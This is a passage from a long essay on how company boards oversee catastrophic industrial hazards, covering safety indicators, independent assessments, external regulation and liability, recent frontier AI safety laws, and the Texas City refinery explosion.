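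Indicators are least useful for hazards that nobody has identified, because a company can count overdue tests only for safeguards it already has. Boeing could have completed every scheduled inspection of the 737 MAX without discovering that its software should not have depended on a single sensor. All five BP refineries that the Baker Panel examined had active programmes for analysing hazards, but the panel found that the system as a whole did not ensure that staff identified hazards adequately or analysed them rigorously.

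Tier 3 reports sometimes uncover a hazard by chance. In one of CCPS's examples, inspectors found an emergency vent pipe completely blocked by iron scale, because moisture had travelled back into it from other equipment. A board can also monitor the search for hazards. By 2006 BP's measures included the percentage of required major-accident risk assessments it had completed and the percentage of the resulting recommendations it had carried out. These percentages don't measure the quality of the assessments, so directors also need someone to examine the assessments themselves.

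If a board appoints an expert director, the other directors may defer to that person. A banker or lawyer may feel foolish asking about overdue tests when the former refinery manager on the board is satisfied. The expert may also overlook the same risks as the rest of the industry. Other companies besides BP used injury rates to judge process safety, so a director whom BP recruited from a competitor in 2004 might not have found the practice odd.

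The OECD's approach of training every director partly addresses this, as does the principle that one director should challenge the process, provided the others do not leave the job entirely to that director. Training also has limits, because a short course will not enable a lawyer to judge whether a pressure vessel is safe. The most sensible reading of the four bodies' advice is that boards need both an expert and colleagues who understand enough to disagree with the expert.

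### How far boards have followed the advice

Companies appear to have adopted the indicators more readily than boards have discussed them. In 2012, two years after the Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, CSB reported significant progress in refining but found that offshore companies still concentrated on personal safety and on infrequent lagging indicators (Insurance Journal, 2012). BP told the investigators that it was working on a fuller set of offshore measures. API has since revised its standard twice, most recently in August 2021, according to the trade publication Inspectioneering. The industry therefore still maintains the standard, but the revisions are not evidence of how many boards see the results.

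The evidence about boardrooms is thin and mostly discouraging. The 2006 report for HSE found that directors were still unclear about their role in health and safety, five years after British authorities had issued voluntary guidance on it. The report covered workplace safety in general, but the Baker Panel thought the same confusion might extend to process safety. CSB's 2020 guidance cited a survey of executives that found process safety among the topics boards discussed least. DuPont's consulting business conducted the survey, and it had a commercial interest in finding neglect because it sells safety advice.

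The lawyers Broome and Grucza suggested in *Chemical Safety Board's New "Best Practice Guidance for Corporate Boards of Directors"* (2020) that boards spend more time on regulatory compliance partly because fines and violations are easy to count, while even plant managers find leading indicators of safety difficult. They did not think that directors were indifferent.

No board is obliged to follow the four bodies' advice. CSB had wanted the US offshore safety regulator to issue the 2020 guidance, but the regulator declined, saying it lacked the legal authority. CSB then published the guidance itself, remarking that voluntary advice requires no such authority. Broome and Grucza point out that shareholders who sue directors could still use the guidance to support their case.

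Britain has since gone further on competence. The Institute of Directors' *Business risk management competency for board members of high hazard industries* sets out a standard for what people who attend board meetings should know about managing major hazards. The standard covers the petrochemical, nuclear, rail and offshore energy industries, among others, and applies to everyone who attends, not just one specialist. The Process Safety Forum, a group of trade associations from hazardous industries, maintains it. The Institute of Directors says the standard strengthens governance and wins stakeholders' trust, but gives no figures on how many boards use it or whether their decisions have changed.

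## The view that boards need independent risk assessments

Even with better indicators, management still controls the figures that boards receive. Advocates of independent risk assessments think this is the underlying problem, and their first argument is about incentives.

Managers of hazardous plants earn their pay and promotion largely by keeping the plants running. If a refinery manager shuts a unit to check a doubtful valve, the lost output shows up in that month's results, and nobody will know whether he prevented an accident. If he keeps the unit running, there will probably be no accident. At a badly run plant with a 1-in-100 chance of a major accident each year, a manager who stays for three years has a 97 per cent chance of leaving before one happens (0.99^3).

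The managers a board oversees also write its routine safety summary or supply the figures. Directors cannot ask about an omission they do not know about, and if they want more information, they must ask the people who left it out. On this view, someone outside that reporting chain must therefore assess the hazard and its safeguards and report directly to the board.

As the petrol tank example showed, none of this requires managers to lie. If a company instead tried to change the incentives by paying managers for safety, the bonus would depend on indicators that managers can influence, because major accidents are too rare to base a yearly bonus on.

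### Hopkins on organisational structure

The main scholarly statement of this reasoning is *Organising for Safety* (2019), by the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins. Companies often respond to a disaster with campaigns to change employees' attitudes. Hopkins thinks these seldom work, because a company's culture depends largely on its structure. When each site or business unit controls its own safety decisions, production and profit tend to come first, so he favours central control of major risks. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure* (2019) calls the book a radical departure from his earlier work on culture.

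Hopkins developed the argument from his analysis of BP's Texas City refinery. According to Savitha Balu's thesis on that analysis, safety information travels up through managers who answer for operations, and those with commercial priorities can discount it on the way. Hopkins proposes that engineers and safety specialists report to head office through a separate line, independent of the business managers. Under that arrangement, the engineer who tested the tank alarm would have answered to a senior engineer elsewhere in the company. The site manager could still have preferred the loose wire, but he could not have ended the matter alone.

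After the Macondo blowout in 2010, BP created a central safety and operational risk department whose head reported to the chief executive, and placed the department's staff in its operating businesses.

Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, in *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, describe three cases at one oil and gas company where decentralisation contributed to bad outcomes. They conclude that safety staff need more central control and more independence from business pressure. The cases make it believable that decentralisation can have this effect, but they cannot show how often it does, or whether a centralised company would have avoided the same problems.

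Hopkins's separate reporting line also stays inside the company. It protects specialists from site and divisional managers, but a chief executive has commercial priorities too and can discount a warning as easily as a site manager can. The argument for having specialists report to the board extends Hopkins's reasoning to the chief executive.

### Four kinds of independence

An assessor can be independent in some ways but not in others. Blue Bell's sanitation auditors came from outside the company, but the directors heard their findings from the vice president who ran operations.

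An assessor's independence depends largely on who appoints and pays them. A site manager can pick a lenient firm and drop a strict one. A board committee has less reason to do this, and a regulator or insurer has even less. The company usually ends up paying, but it can agree the fee and the length of the contract beforehand so that the assessor doesn't lose money by writing an unwelcome report.

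If risk assessors report to managers rather than to the board, those managers can soften the findings before directors read them. A consultant may write a frank forty-page report for the head of operations, who then gives the board a one-paragraph summary. Internal auditors, whom some researchers want frontier AI companies to appoint, normally report directly to the board, but the company still pays them.

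Even an independent assessor depends on managers almost as much as the directors do if she sees only the documents managers give her. To learn about the petrol tanks, she would need to read the maintenance files, talk to the engineer in private and test some alarms herself.

The scope of an assessment is easy to overlook, but an assessor with a narrow question can give an honest answer that is useless to the board. If the board asked only whether the storage site does its tests on time, she could report that it does 97 per cent of them on time without checking whether the alarms work. She would have to check the alarms if the board asked whether a tank could overflow without anyone noticing.

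### Peer evaluation of US nuclear plants

The US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO is a private non-profit whose members include every company that operates a US nuclear power station.

INPO evaluates each station about every two years. The team usually has about 20 people, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. Some are full-time inspectors, and others are staff on loan from other companies' stations. They study the station's records, then spend about two weeks on site watching control-room operators and maintenance crews at work and interviewing staff. They compare what they see with INPO's standards of excellence, which go beyond the legal minimum. The team discusses its findings with the station's managers and presents them to the company's chief executive. INPO also grades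 the station from 1 (best) to 5.

INPO gives each utility its own assessment and announces the grades at a conference of utility chief executives, where a chief executive with a poor grade has to face his peers. It does not publish the grades. A utility's outside directors may therefore depend on the chief executive to pass the results on, unless INPO goes to the board directly, as it did in the Peach Bottom episode of the 1980s.

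Peers have a reason to be strict that a hired consultant lacks, because a serious accident at one station could threaten every other company's licence to operate. Grades also affect what companies pay the industry's mutual insurer. Claims Journal (2010) attributed INPO's success to harsh but private reviews and the involvement of chief executives, more than to federal authority or penalties. Privacy may make managers more willing to show an evaluator their problems, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the evaluations are any good.

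Claims Journal noted that US reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time a year after the Three Mile Island accident, and more than 90 per cent of the time in the three years before its report. This is weak evidence about safety because the figure measures output, and because federal regulation and the companies' own management changed over the same decades.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is independent of the station it evaluates but not of the industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes INPO's board of directors as made up of utility executives. An advisory council of 9 to 15 people, mainly from outside the industry, offers other opinions but does not run the institute.

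The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill called for sweeping reform of the oil industry's safety culture under the heading "Safety is not proprietary". It suggested that the industry create a self-policing body modeled on the nuclear industry's INPO. Oil companies may have less reason to police one another than nuclear companies do, since most refineries and rigs keep operating after a competitor's accident.

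### The tailings standard

Tailings are the waste left after a mine has extracted metal from crushed rock, often a wet slurry stored behind a dam. After the Brumadinho collapse, three organisations commissioned the *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* (2020): the United Nations Environment Programme; the Principles for Responsible Investment, a network of investors; and the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), which represents large mining companies. Hopkins sat on the expert panel that drafted it. The standard is voluntary, though ICMM's members have committed to following it.

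Each company must appoint at least one accountable executive, who answers directly to the chief executive for the safety of the dams. This person may delegate tasks but not accountability. The executive must communicate regularly with the board, and either side can start the conversation. The board must document how it holds the executive to account. Directors therefore no longer depend on the mine manager alone for news of a dam.

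The standard classifies dams by the harm a failure could do. If a failure would probably kill more than ten people, the company must appoint an independent tailings review board, a panel of outside engineers who have never been directly involved in designing or operating that dam. The panel reviews the dam from planning to closure and receives the company's risk assessments, which the company must update at least every three years. For less dangerous dams, the company may appoint a single senior reviewer instead.

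A separate contractor must fully review the safety of the most dangerous dams at least every five years. The same contractor cannot review a dam twice in a row, which reduces the temptation to please the client. The company must also publish a summary of the main findings.

The review board has no authority over the company, despite its name, and it reports to the accountable executive, not to the directors. The executive has good reason to listen to the reviewers, since he will be held responsible for a failure. But he decides how to describe their doubts to the directors, so any directors who want the reviewers' unedited opinion have to ask for it.

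### The EPA's rule on audit reports

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went further in 2024 by naming a board committee as a recipient of outside audit reports. Its Risk Management Program covers roughly 12,000 facilities that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. These facilities must audit their own compliance every three years. Under the 2024 rule, facilities in the stricter two of the programme's three tiers must hire an outside auditor after a single reportable accident. The regulator can also order an outside audit if conditions at a site are dangerous.

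The company chooses and pays the auditor. The federal regulation *§ 68.80 Third-party audits* (eCFR) sets the conditions for the most demanding tier. The auditor must know the type of plant, act impartially and gain nothing from the outcome beyond the fee. Nobody who worked on the audit for the auditing firm may take a job with the company for two years afterwards. The audit team may include the plant's own staff if an independent auditor leads it. The final report must summarise any significant changes from the draft, so a reader can see whether the findings became milder.

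The auditor gives the report to the company, which has up to 90 days to answer each finding and set a schedule for repairs. A senior officer must certify the response under penalty of law. Management must then immediately send the report and response to the board's audit committee, or to a comparable committee or person if there is one. Directors receive the auditor's own words, but perhaps three months after management does and together with management's reply. The auditor has no duty to meet the directors.

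The rule was still in the federal code in June 2026, but its future is doubtful. Several of the 2024 obligations, including these audits, do not begin until May 2027, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, so there is no evidence yet of what directors do with the reports.

In February 2026 the EPA proposed either to abolish the audit requirement or to limit it to facilities with two accidents in five years and end it after ten years. The limited version would also change the provision on reporting to boards, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Spencer Fane counted about 31,000 comments and expected a final rule in late 2026 (*EPA proposes significant revisions to risk management program regulations*). Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* still described the changes as a proposal on 24 September. DLA Piper's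 *EPA proposes rollback of prescriptive risk management program* (2026) reports that a court challenge to the 2024 rule is on hold in the meantime.

EPA has changed course before. It introduced third-party audits in 2017, withdrew them in 2019 before most of the 2017 rule had taken effect, and restored them in 2024.

| | Who appoints and pays | Who receives the findings | What the assessor may see | Who sets the scope |
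|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO evaluation | INPO, which its members fund | The company, with grades for all utility chief executives | Staff, records and work in progress | INPO |
| Tailings review board | The mining company | The accountable executive | The dam's design, operation, monitoring and risk assessments | The standard, in broad terms |
| EPA's 2024 rule | The company | Management, which must forward them to the audit committee | The audit section sets no terms | The rule, which limits the audit to compliance |

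The argument calls for an assessor who reports straight to the board, and none of these arrangements routinely provides one.

### Objections to outside assessment

The EPA now makes many of the arguments against its own rule on third-party audits. In *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the agency says it has no quantitative data showing that these audits improve compliance more than self-audits do, and does not know whether there are enough qualified auditors. It adds that staff cannot do other safety work while they are attending to auditors, and that a poor audit could lead them to work on the wrong problems. The agency still believes that some facilities audit themselves inadequately, and it will keep using outside auditors in enforcement settlements.

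A company can limit the cost by choosing carefully which sites to assess, and a first accident is a useful warning. By EPA's count, 35 per cent of the 801 facilities with a reportable accident between 2004 and 2013 had another within ten years. Only about 6 per cent of all facilities in the programme had any reportable accident between 2014 and 2023, although part of the gap may exist only because large, complex plants have more accidents. EPA cites the 522 facilities (65 per cent) that did not have another accident as a reason not to audit every facility after one.

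Waiting for an accident is a poor way to choose sites for an audit if the first accident could be the catastrophe. The regulator's power to order an audit because of dangerous conditions partly dealt with this problem, but both of the agency's proposals would remove that power on the grounds that nobody had defined "conditions". The tailings standard has a better test for a major hazard, based on how many people a failure could kill.

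Outsiders also know less than the people who run the plant. In the petrol tank example, the company's own engineer understood the danger best. INPO deals with this by borrowing staff from other stations, and the EPA by allowing plant employees on the audit team. A tailings review board can follow one dam for decades, but reviewers who approved a design ten years ago may be reluctant to find fault with it now, so they lose some independence as they gain knowledge. The standard uses both a long-serving panel and a changing contractor, which is a sensible compromise.

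A more serious objection is that an assessment can give directors false comfort. Suppose that one site in ten has a grave hidden fault, and that an assessor finds such faults 60 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance that a site has such a fault falls from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent. The report is useful, but directors who treat it as proof of safety will be wrong at about one in 23 of the sites with clean reports. They can guard against this by requiring the assessor to state what she did not examine and how confident she is.

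Managers may hide problems by tidying up before a visit, coaching staff or keeping an awkward opinion out of the files. If concealment halves the assessor's success rate to 30 per cent, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault only to about 7 per cent. Sending findings to the board may give managers more reason to conceal problems, because they have more to lose. Unannounced visits, private interviews and physical tests make hiding them harder, so the assessor's access matters as much as whom the assessor reports to.

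The remaining objection is that an outside assessor blurs responsibility. Managers may stop looking for faults they expect the assessor to find, and the assessor may assume that managers have disclosed everything important. HSE lists diffusion of responsibility among the eight themes it identified in its study of ten disasters. The tailings standard addresses this by keeping one executive accountable whatever the reviewers advise, and the EPA by requiring a senior officer to sign for the company's response. Directors still have to decide what to do when the executive and the reviewers disagree, and a board without technical knowledge may side with the executive because it knows the executive better.

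## The view that the decisive check must lie outside the company

Even when an assessor reports straight to the directors, the directors still make the decision, and they owe their duties to the company. Some people therefore think that no board paper, however honest, can be the main protection against a major hazard. They want a public authority to decide whether a plant may operate, to inspect it, and to hold directors personally liable if they neglect its dangers.

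A hypothetical case shows why better information might not be enough. A company worth £5 billion can add £100 million to its value by running a plant that has a 1-in-100 chance of an accident causing £20 billion of damage. The expected damage is £200 million, twice the benefit, so the plant should stay shut. But shareholders cannot lose more than the £5 billion their company is worth. Their expected loss is £50 million, so running the plant gains them about £50 million on average. A board that considered only their interests would approve it, even if an independent risk assessment confirmed these figures.

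Real directors also care about the people who live near the plant, and many would refuse such a bargain. Supporters of outside control can accept this and still argue that neighbours should not have to depend on the directors' consciences, especially when a more cautious board would lose business to a less cautious one.

### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform operated by Occidental in the British North Sea, and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the night shift had probably started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. The platform had a work permit system to prevent this. Occidental's managers had heard of no serious problems with the permits and took that as evidence that the system worked.

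The Department of Energy was then responsible for both offshore safety and developing Britain's oil. Cullen wanted a single safety regulator without that conflict. Barrell (1992) describes Cullen's proposal for a separate HSE division, with its own specialist inspectors, that would deal only with offshore safety. The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations.

Cullen's first recommendation also changed what companies had to do. Inspectors had previously enforced one rigid set of rules on every platform, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991). Under the new regime, each operator must submit a safety case that identifies the hazards on its own platform and shows how it will control them, and HSE accepts or refuses it. The regulations took effect in May 1993, and *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996) dates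 the end of the transition to November 1995. Operating a platform without an accepted safety case is a criminal offence, according to a UK government note on the 2005 version of the regulations.

The regime can give directors better information. Unlike a routine safety summary, which covers the last quarter, a safety case covers the whole hazard, including accidents that have never happened. The regulator's questions come from specialists who have read other companies' safety cases and have no stake in the platform's output. If the regulator refused a safety case, production would stop, so managers would also find it hard to keep the refusal from the board.

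In the petrol tank example, a regulator with this power could have asked for proof that all twelve alarms worked. The site manager could not then have blamed the failed test on a loose wire without evidence. But the regulator would have needed a reason to ask, and a safety case accepted two years earlier would not have mentioned the failed test. The managers who preferred the loose-wire explanation would also have been responsible for updating the safety case.

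Directors may also treat the regulator's acceptance of a safety case as just another item marked satisfactory. A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and a manager can reduce it to the single line "accepted by HSE". The European Union's 2013 directive on offshore safety, adopted after the Macondo blowout, tries to prevent this by requiring a company's policy on preventing major accidents to make the board responsible for ensuring that the policy works in practice. Even consultants who work with safety cases have doubted whether they remain useful. In their conference paper *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, Thompson and Taylor (2018) asked how to make them more relevant.

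### Personal liability in New Zealand

A regulator that can close a plant puts pressure on the company, and New Zealand also puts pressure on the people who run it. After an explosion at the Pike River coal mine killed 29 men in 2010, a government taskforce reported that the country's workplace safety system was failing. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Changes to health and safety law* (2026) traces both the regulator and the current law to that report.

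Section 44 of the New Zealand Parliament's *Health and Safety at Work Act 2015* requires a company's officers, including its directors and chief executive, to exercise due diligence to ensure that the company meets its safety duties. The law compares them with a reasonable officer in the same position. Due diligence includes taking reasonable steps to:

1. keep up to date with health and safety matters;
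2. understand the company's operations and their hazards;
3. ensure that the company has, and uses, suitable resources and processes to control the risks;
4. ensure that it has processes for receiving information about incidents and hazards and responding in good time;
5. ensure that it has, and follows, processes for complying with the law;
6. verify that these resources and processes exist and are in use.

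The fourth step resembles the duty in *Caremark*, but the sixth goes well beyond it. Delaware generally protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them, whereas a New Zealand director must take reasonable steps to check.

The two duties also differ in enforcement. In Delaware a shareholder sues for the company's losses and must prove bad faith. In New Zealand a regulator prosecutes, and for most offences it does not have to prove intent. The regulator can act before anyone is hurt, and a court can convict an officer whether or not it convicts the company. An officer who exposes someone to a risk of death or serious harm by breaching the duty faces a fine of up to NZ$300,000. If the officer was reckless, the maximum is a fine of NZ$600,000, five years in prison, or both. Insurers paid the Boeing directors' settlement, but the New Zealand Act prohibits insurance against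 its fines.

The most important test so far was the prosecution of Tony Gibson, chief executive of the company that ran the Port of Auckland. Maritime NZ, the regulator for ports and shipping, charged him after a falling container killed Pala'amo Kalati, a stevedore, at the port in August 2020. According to the Courts of New Zealand summary, the charge included failing to take reasonable steps to ensure a clear exclusion zone around working cranes and failing to verify that the necessary safeguards were in place. A court found him guilty in 2024 and fined him NZ$130,000. Russell McVeagh, a law firm, says he was the first director or executive of a large New Zealand company convicted under section 44.

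Gibson appealed, arguing that his responsibilities stopped at policies, reporting lines and governance structures. The High Court rejected that argument in March 2026, as maritimelaw.co.nz's *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand [2026] NZHC 813* reports. The judge accepted that Gibson took some useful steps. But according to Lane Neave's *Appeal dismissed*, the omission most directly linked to the death was his failure to ensure that the company properly monitored work on the night shift. This suggests that asking only whether a reporting system exists may not be enough for a director.

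The case offers less guidance on part-time directors. Maritime NZ did not charge the port's non-executives. Simpson Grierson's *High Court upholds Gibson conviction* connects this with Gibson's complaint that the regulator had singled him out. A chief executive can visit a night shift more easily than a director who attends eight meetings a year, and courts have not yet decided how much checking they expect from such a director at a large company.

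New Zealand's Parliament has since narrowed the duty. As introduced, the *Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill* made the list of steps exhaustive and limited the duty to a person's governance role, but kept the requirement to verify. The bill became law in July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 April 2027, according to Simpson Grierson's *Health and safety reform becomes law*. Labour had promised to repeal it, but repeal looks unlikely for now. The November election left neither main bloc with a majority, and Associated Press reported that Labour's leader had apparently conceded defeat. However, New Zealand First, whose support the government would probably need, also wants to revisit parts of the law.

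### Laws on frontier AI

The American and European laws below rely mainly on disclosure, and Illinois has added an audit requirement. None of them requires a frontier AI developer to get a regulator to accept a safety case before releasing a model.

| Law | Timing | Outside checks | Main disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No compulsory annual audit | Safety framework, reports on new models, serious incidents |
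| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No compulsory annual audit | Much the same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Annual independent audit of compliance | Much the same as California, plus a redacted audit report |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 | The code of practice provides for external evaluators in many cases | Risk assessments and serious incidents, reported to the authorities |

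California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. It also gives directors a source of information other than management. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns and, at least every quarter, share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors. They do not have to share them with a director whom an employee has accused. The developer pays any penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

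New York's RAISE Act is similar. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither state requires an annual outside audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The bill's engrossed text, published by the Illinois General Assembly as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the audit for developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest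 in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

The auditor may see all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

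Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law's audit requirement as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. This is an advance, but the audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, which let each developer define its own risk thresholds, so a company could comply fully with a weak framework. The company also appoints and pays the auditor, and the audit provision, unlike the EPA's 2024 rule on chemical plants, does not require anyone to send the report to the board.

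Two other California bills dealt with AI certifiers and auditors. As first proposed in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Neither had become law by the end of 2025.

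The European Union comes closest to giving a public authority the final decision. Its AI Act makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. A developer can release a model before the Commission evaluates it, so these powers do not amount to an offshore-style permit. The accompanying voluntary code of practice covers boards in more detail than the Act does. Its signatories agree to make someone responsible for giving assurance about the company's risk controls to the board in its supervisory role, or to another suitable independent body.

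### Regulators depend on companies too

Critics of outside control reply that regulators face many of the same problems as directors. They get most of their information from the company, rarely have enough specialists, and may come to share the industry's outlook. A law can also go unused. Before Gibson's conviction, Dabee wrote in *How to Regulate the Due Diligence Duties of Officers* that there had been no reported enforcement against officers under New Zealand's Act.

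The FAA's handling of the 737 MAX is a good test of this reply, because no airliner can enter service in the United States without the agency's approval. The FAA had delegated much of the checking of the aircraft to Boeing's own employees. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed. The group did not know that Boeing had extended the new software to low-speed flight, and it removed references to the software from its report. Pilots' manuals and training materials then left it out as well.

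The FAA did not ground the Boeing 737 MAX after the Lion Air crash either, even after estimating that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. China's regulator grounded the aircraft the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and the FAA did so two days later, after many other countries had acted.

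The critics are therefore right that a regulator's power to refuse permission is effective only to the extent that the regulator is well informed and willing to use it. But the case is not a reason to leave the decision to Boeing's board, which had not grounded the aircraft after the first crash either. Having several regulators helped, because China's could act without waiting for the FAA.

A company's board also affects how well a regulator can do its job. Directors can order managers to give inspectors the engineer's original report, and can dismiss anyone who misleads the inspectors. A regulator that wants a full account of a hazard therefore has good reason to care what the board asks for. The board's influence may matter particularly in Illinois, where the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency will receive the audit reports in redacted form.

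## Can routine safety summaries warn of a catastrophe?

Routine safety summaries tend to reassure directors by showing that there has been no disaster and that fewer people are getting hurt. Simple statistics show how much reassurance a record without disasters should give. A large study of US chemical facilities provides evidence on injury rates, and official inquiries have examined what companies measured and what they missed before the disasters at Texas City, Macondo and Pike River.

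### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose that every plant has the same chance, p, of a disaster in any year, and that the years are independent. The chance of getting through n plant-years without a disaster is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5 per cent and solve for p:

- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
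- for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n

If the true risk were higher than 3/n, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound.

A company that has run five refineries for ten years without a disaster has 50 disaster-free plant-years, so the upper bound on its disaster rate is 3/50, or 6 per cent per plant-year. At that rate, the company would have about a one-in-four chance of at least one disaster next year, and could expect one about every three years. Ten years without a disaster are not enough to rule out this risk, which no sensible board would knowingly accept.

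The true risk may be far below this bound, but directors need some other reason to believe that it is, such as the design of the plants or the results of inspections. Suppose they first think it equally likely that all five refineries are like the well-run plant in the earlier example (a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance) or that all five are like the badly run one (1 in 100). The chance of ten clean years is 95 per cent in the first case (0.999^50) and 61 per cent in the second (0.99^50). After ten such years, the directors' confidence that the refineries are well run should rise from 50 per cent to only about 61 per cent.

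Ruling out a risk above 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 plant-years without a catastrophe, or 600 years for this company. Pooling records across the industry would be much quicker, but it would give the industry's average, and a board needs to know whether its own plants are worse than average. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant. If equipment is wearing out, the early years make the plant look safer than it now is. The US offshore safety regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), has acknowledged that because rare catastrophes account for much of the risk offshore, past incidents are of limited use for predicting it.

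### Injury rates as predictors

The injury rate could still help a board if it rose and fell with the risk of a major accident. Many safety managers believe it does, because they expect a company that is careful about falls to be careful about explosions too. Hopkins, writing about the explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, argued that firms attend to what they measure, so a focus on lost-time injuries can make them complacent about major hazards. Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2008) noted in *Linking OII and RMP data* that neither side seemed to have tested its belief, and set out to do so.

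The researchers combined two sets of US government records for 1996 to 2000. One contained the accident histories that about 15,000 facilities holding dangerous chemicals had filed with the EPA. The other contained injury and illness rates from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. The researchers had to match facilities largely by name and address, and found 1,086 in both sets.

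Facilities that had serious accidents had lower injury rates than those that did not. Fifty-three facilities had an accident that killed someone, caused at least $100,000 of damage, harmed the environment, or made people evacuate or shelter indoors. They averaged 2.6 injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers, compared with 3.5 at the other facilities.

The type of business explains much of this. Poultry processors have many injuries but relatively small stocks of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have few injuries and large stocks. Elliott and colleagues therefore gave each facility a hazard score based on the chemicals it held. Holding twice the EPA's threshold quantity of a chemical added one point, and each further doubling added another.

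After adjusting for this score, the researchers found no statistically significant link between injury rates and accidents. Facilities with more than ten injuries a year per 100 workers seemed more likely to have a chemical accident that hurt someone, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.14). Separate analyses of food processors and chemical manufacturers were also inconclusive. The researchers found no support for treating a low injury rate as a sign of low major-accident risk, and only marginal support for treating a high rate as a warning.

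The study could have missed a real link. About 5 per cent of the matched facilities had one of the serious accidents. Suppose the true figure was 4 per cent for the half with lower injury rates and 6 per cent for the other half, a difference that would matter to a board. A simple comparison of the two halves would detect it only about one time in three. The study also compared injuries and accidents from the same five years, so it did not test whether injury rates predict later accidents. Most of the accidents were far smaller than a refinery explosion, and only three of the 1,086 facilities had a fatal one.

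Even with these limits, the study gives directors reason not to treat a low injury rate as evidence that the major hazards are under control. A very high rate may still be worth investigating. Managers also have a financial reason to keep watching the rate. Elliott and colleagues point out that fewer injuries soon reduce the cost of compensating workers, whereas the savings from preventing a major accident are hard to see.

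### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that they pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The level gauge showed the liquid falling while the tower overfilled, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid escaped through relief valves into a vent system from the 1950s and shot out of the top of the stack. It formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around nearby temporary offices and injured 180 people.

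The refinery's recordable injury rate was very low. OSHA's version of this rate leaves out deaths, while BP's counted a death the same as a minor injury. Twenty-three people had died at the refinery in the 30 years before the explosion. For 2003 and 2004, the injury rate was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus scheme, which based 10 per cent of the bonus on safety and 50 per cent on cost.

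In 2004, observers at the refinery also made 48,000 reports on workers' behaviour. The observation programme did not usually cover safety systems or managers' actions.

A small process safety group at the refinery kept more useful figures on equipment inspections, relief valve tests and progress on agreed safety work. BP left these figures out of the plant's performance contract, managers' personal contracts and the bonus scheme. No BP board member was responsible for checking how well the company's programmes for preventing major accidents worked.

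Senior BP managers outside the refinery knew that it was in trouble. In 2002 a new director of BP's Houston-area sites thought the refinery's equipment was "in complete decline" and, after consulting London, ordered a study. The study team counted more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001 and reported serious concern about the risk of a major accident, but it also called the refinery's personal safety performance excellent. It recommended $235 million of extra maintenance spending, mostly on infrastructure such as storage tanks and docks.

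BP shared the study with executives in London, and the vice president for refining asked how the site had got into such a poor state. A follow-up analysis attributed this to years of cuts, including a 41 per cent fall in maintenance spending during the 1990s. That October the vice president told colleagues that refining was in a financial "crisis mode", and managers at the refinery ordered more savings. The part of the refinery where the explosion later happened fell below the minimum standard on 22 of 24 points in a 2003 assessment of maintenance.

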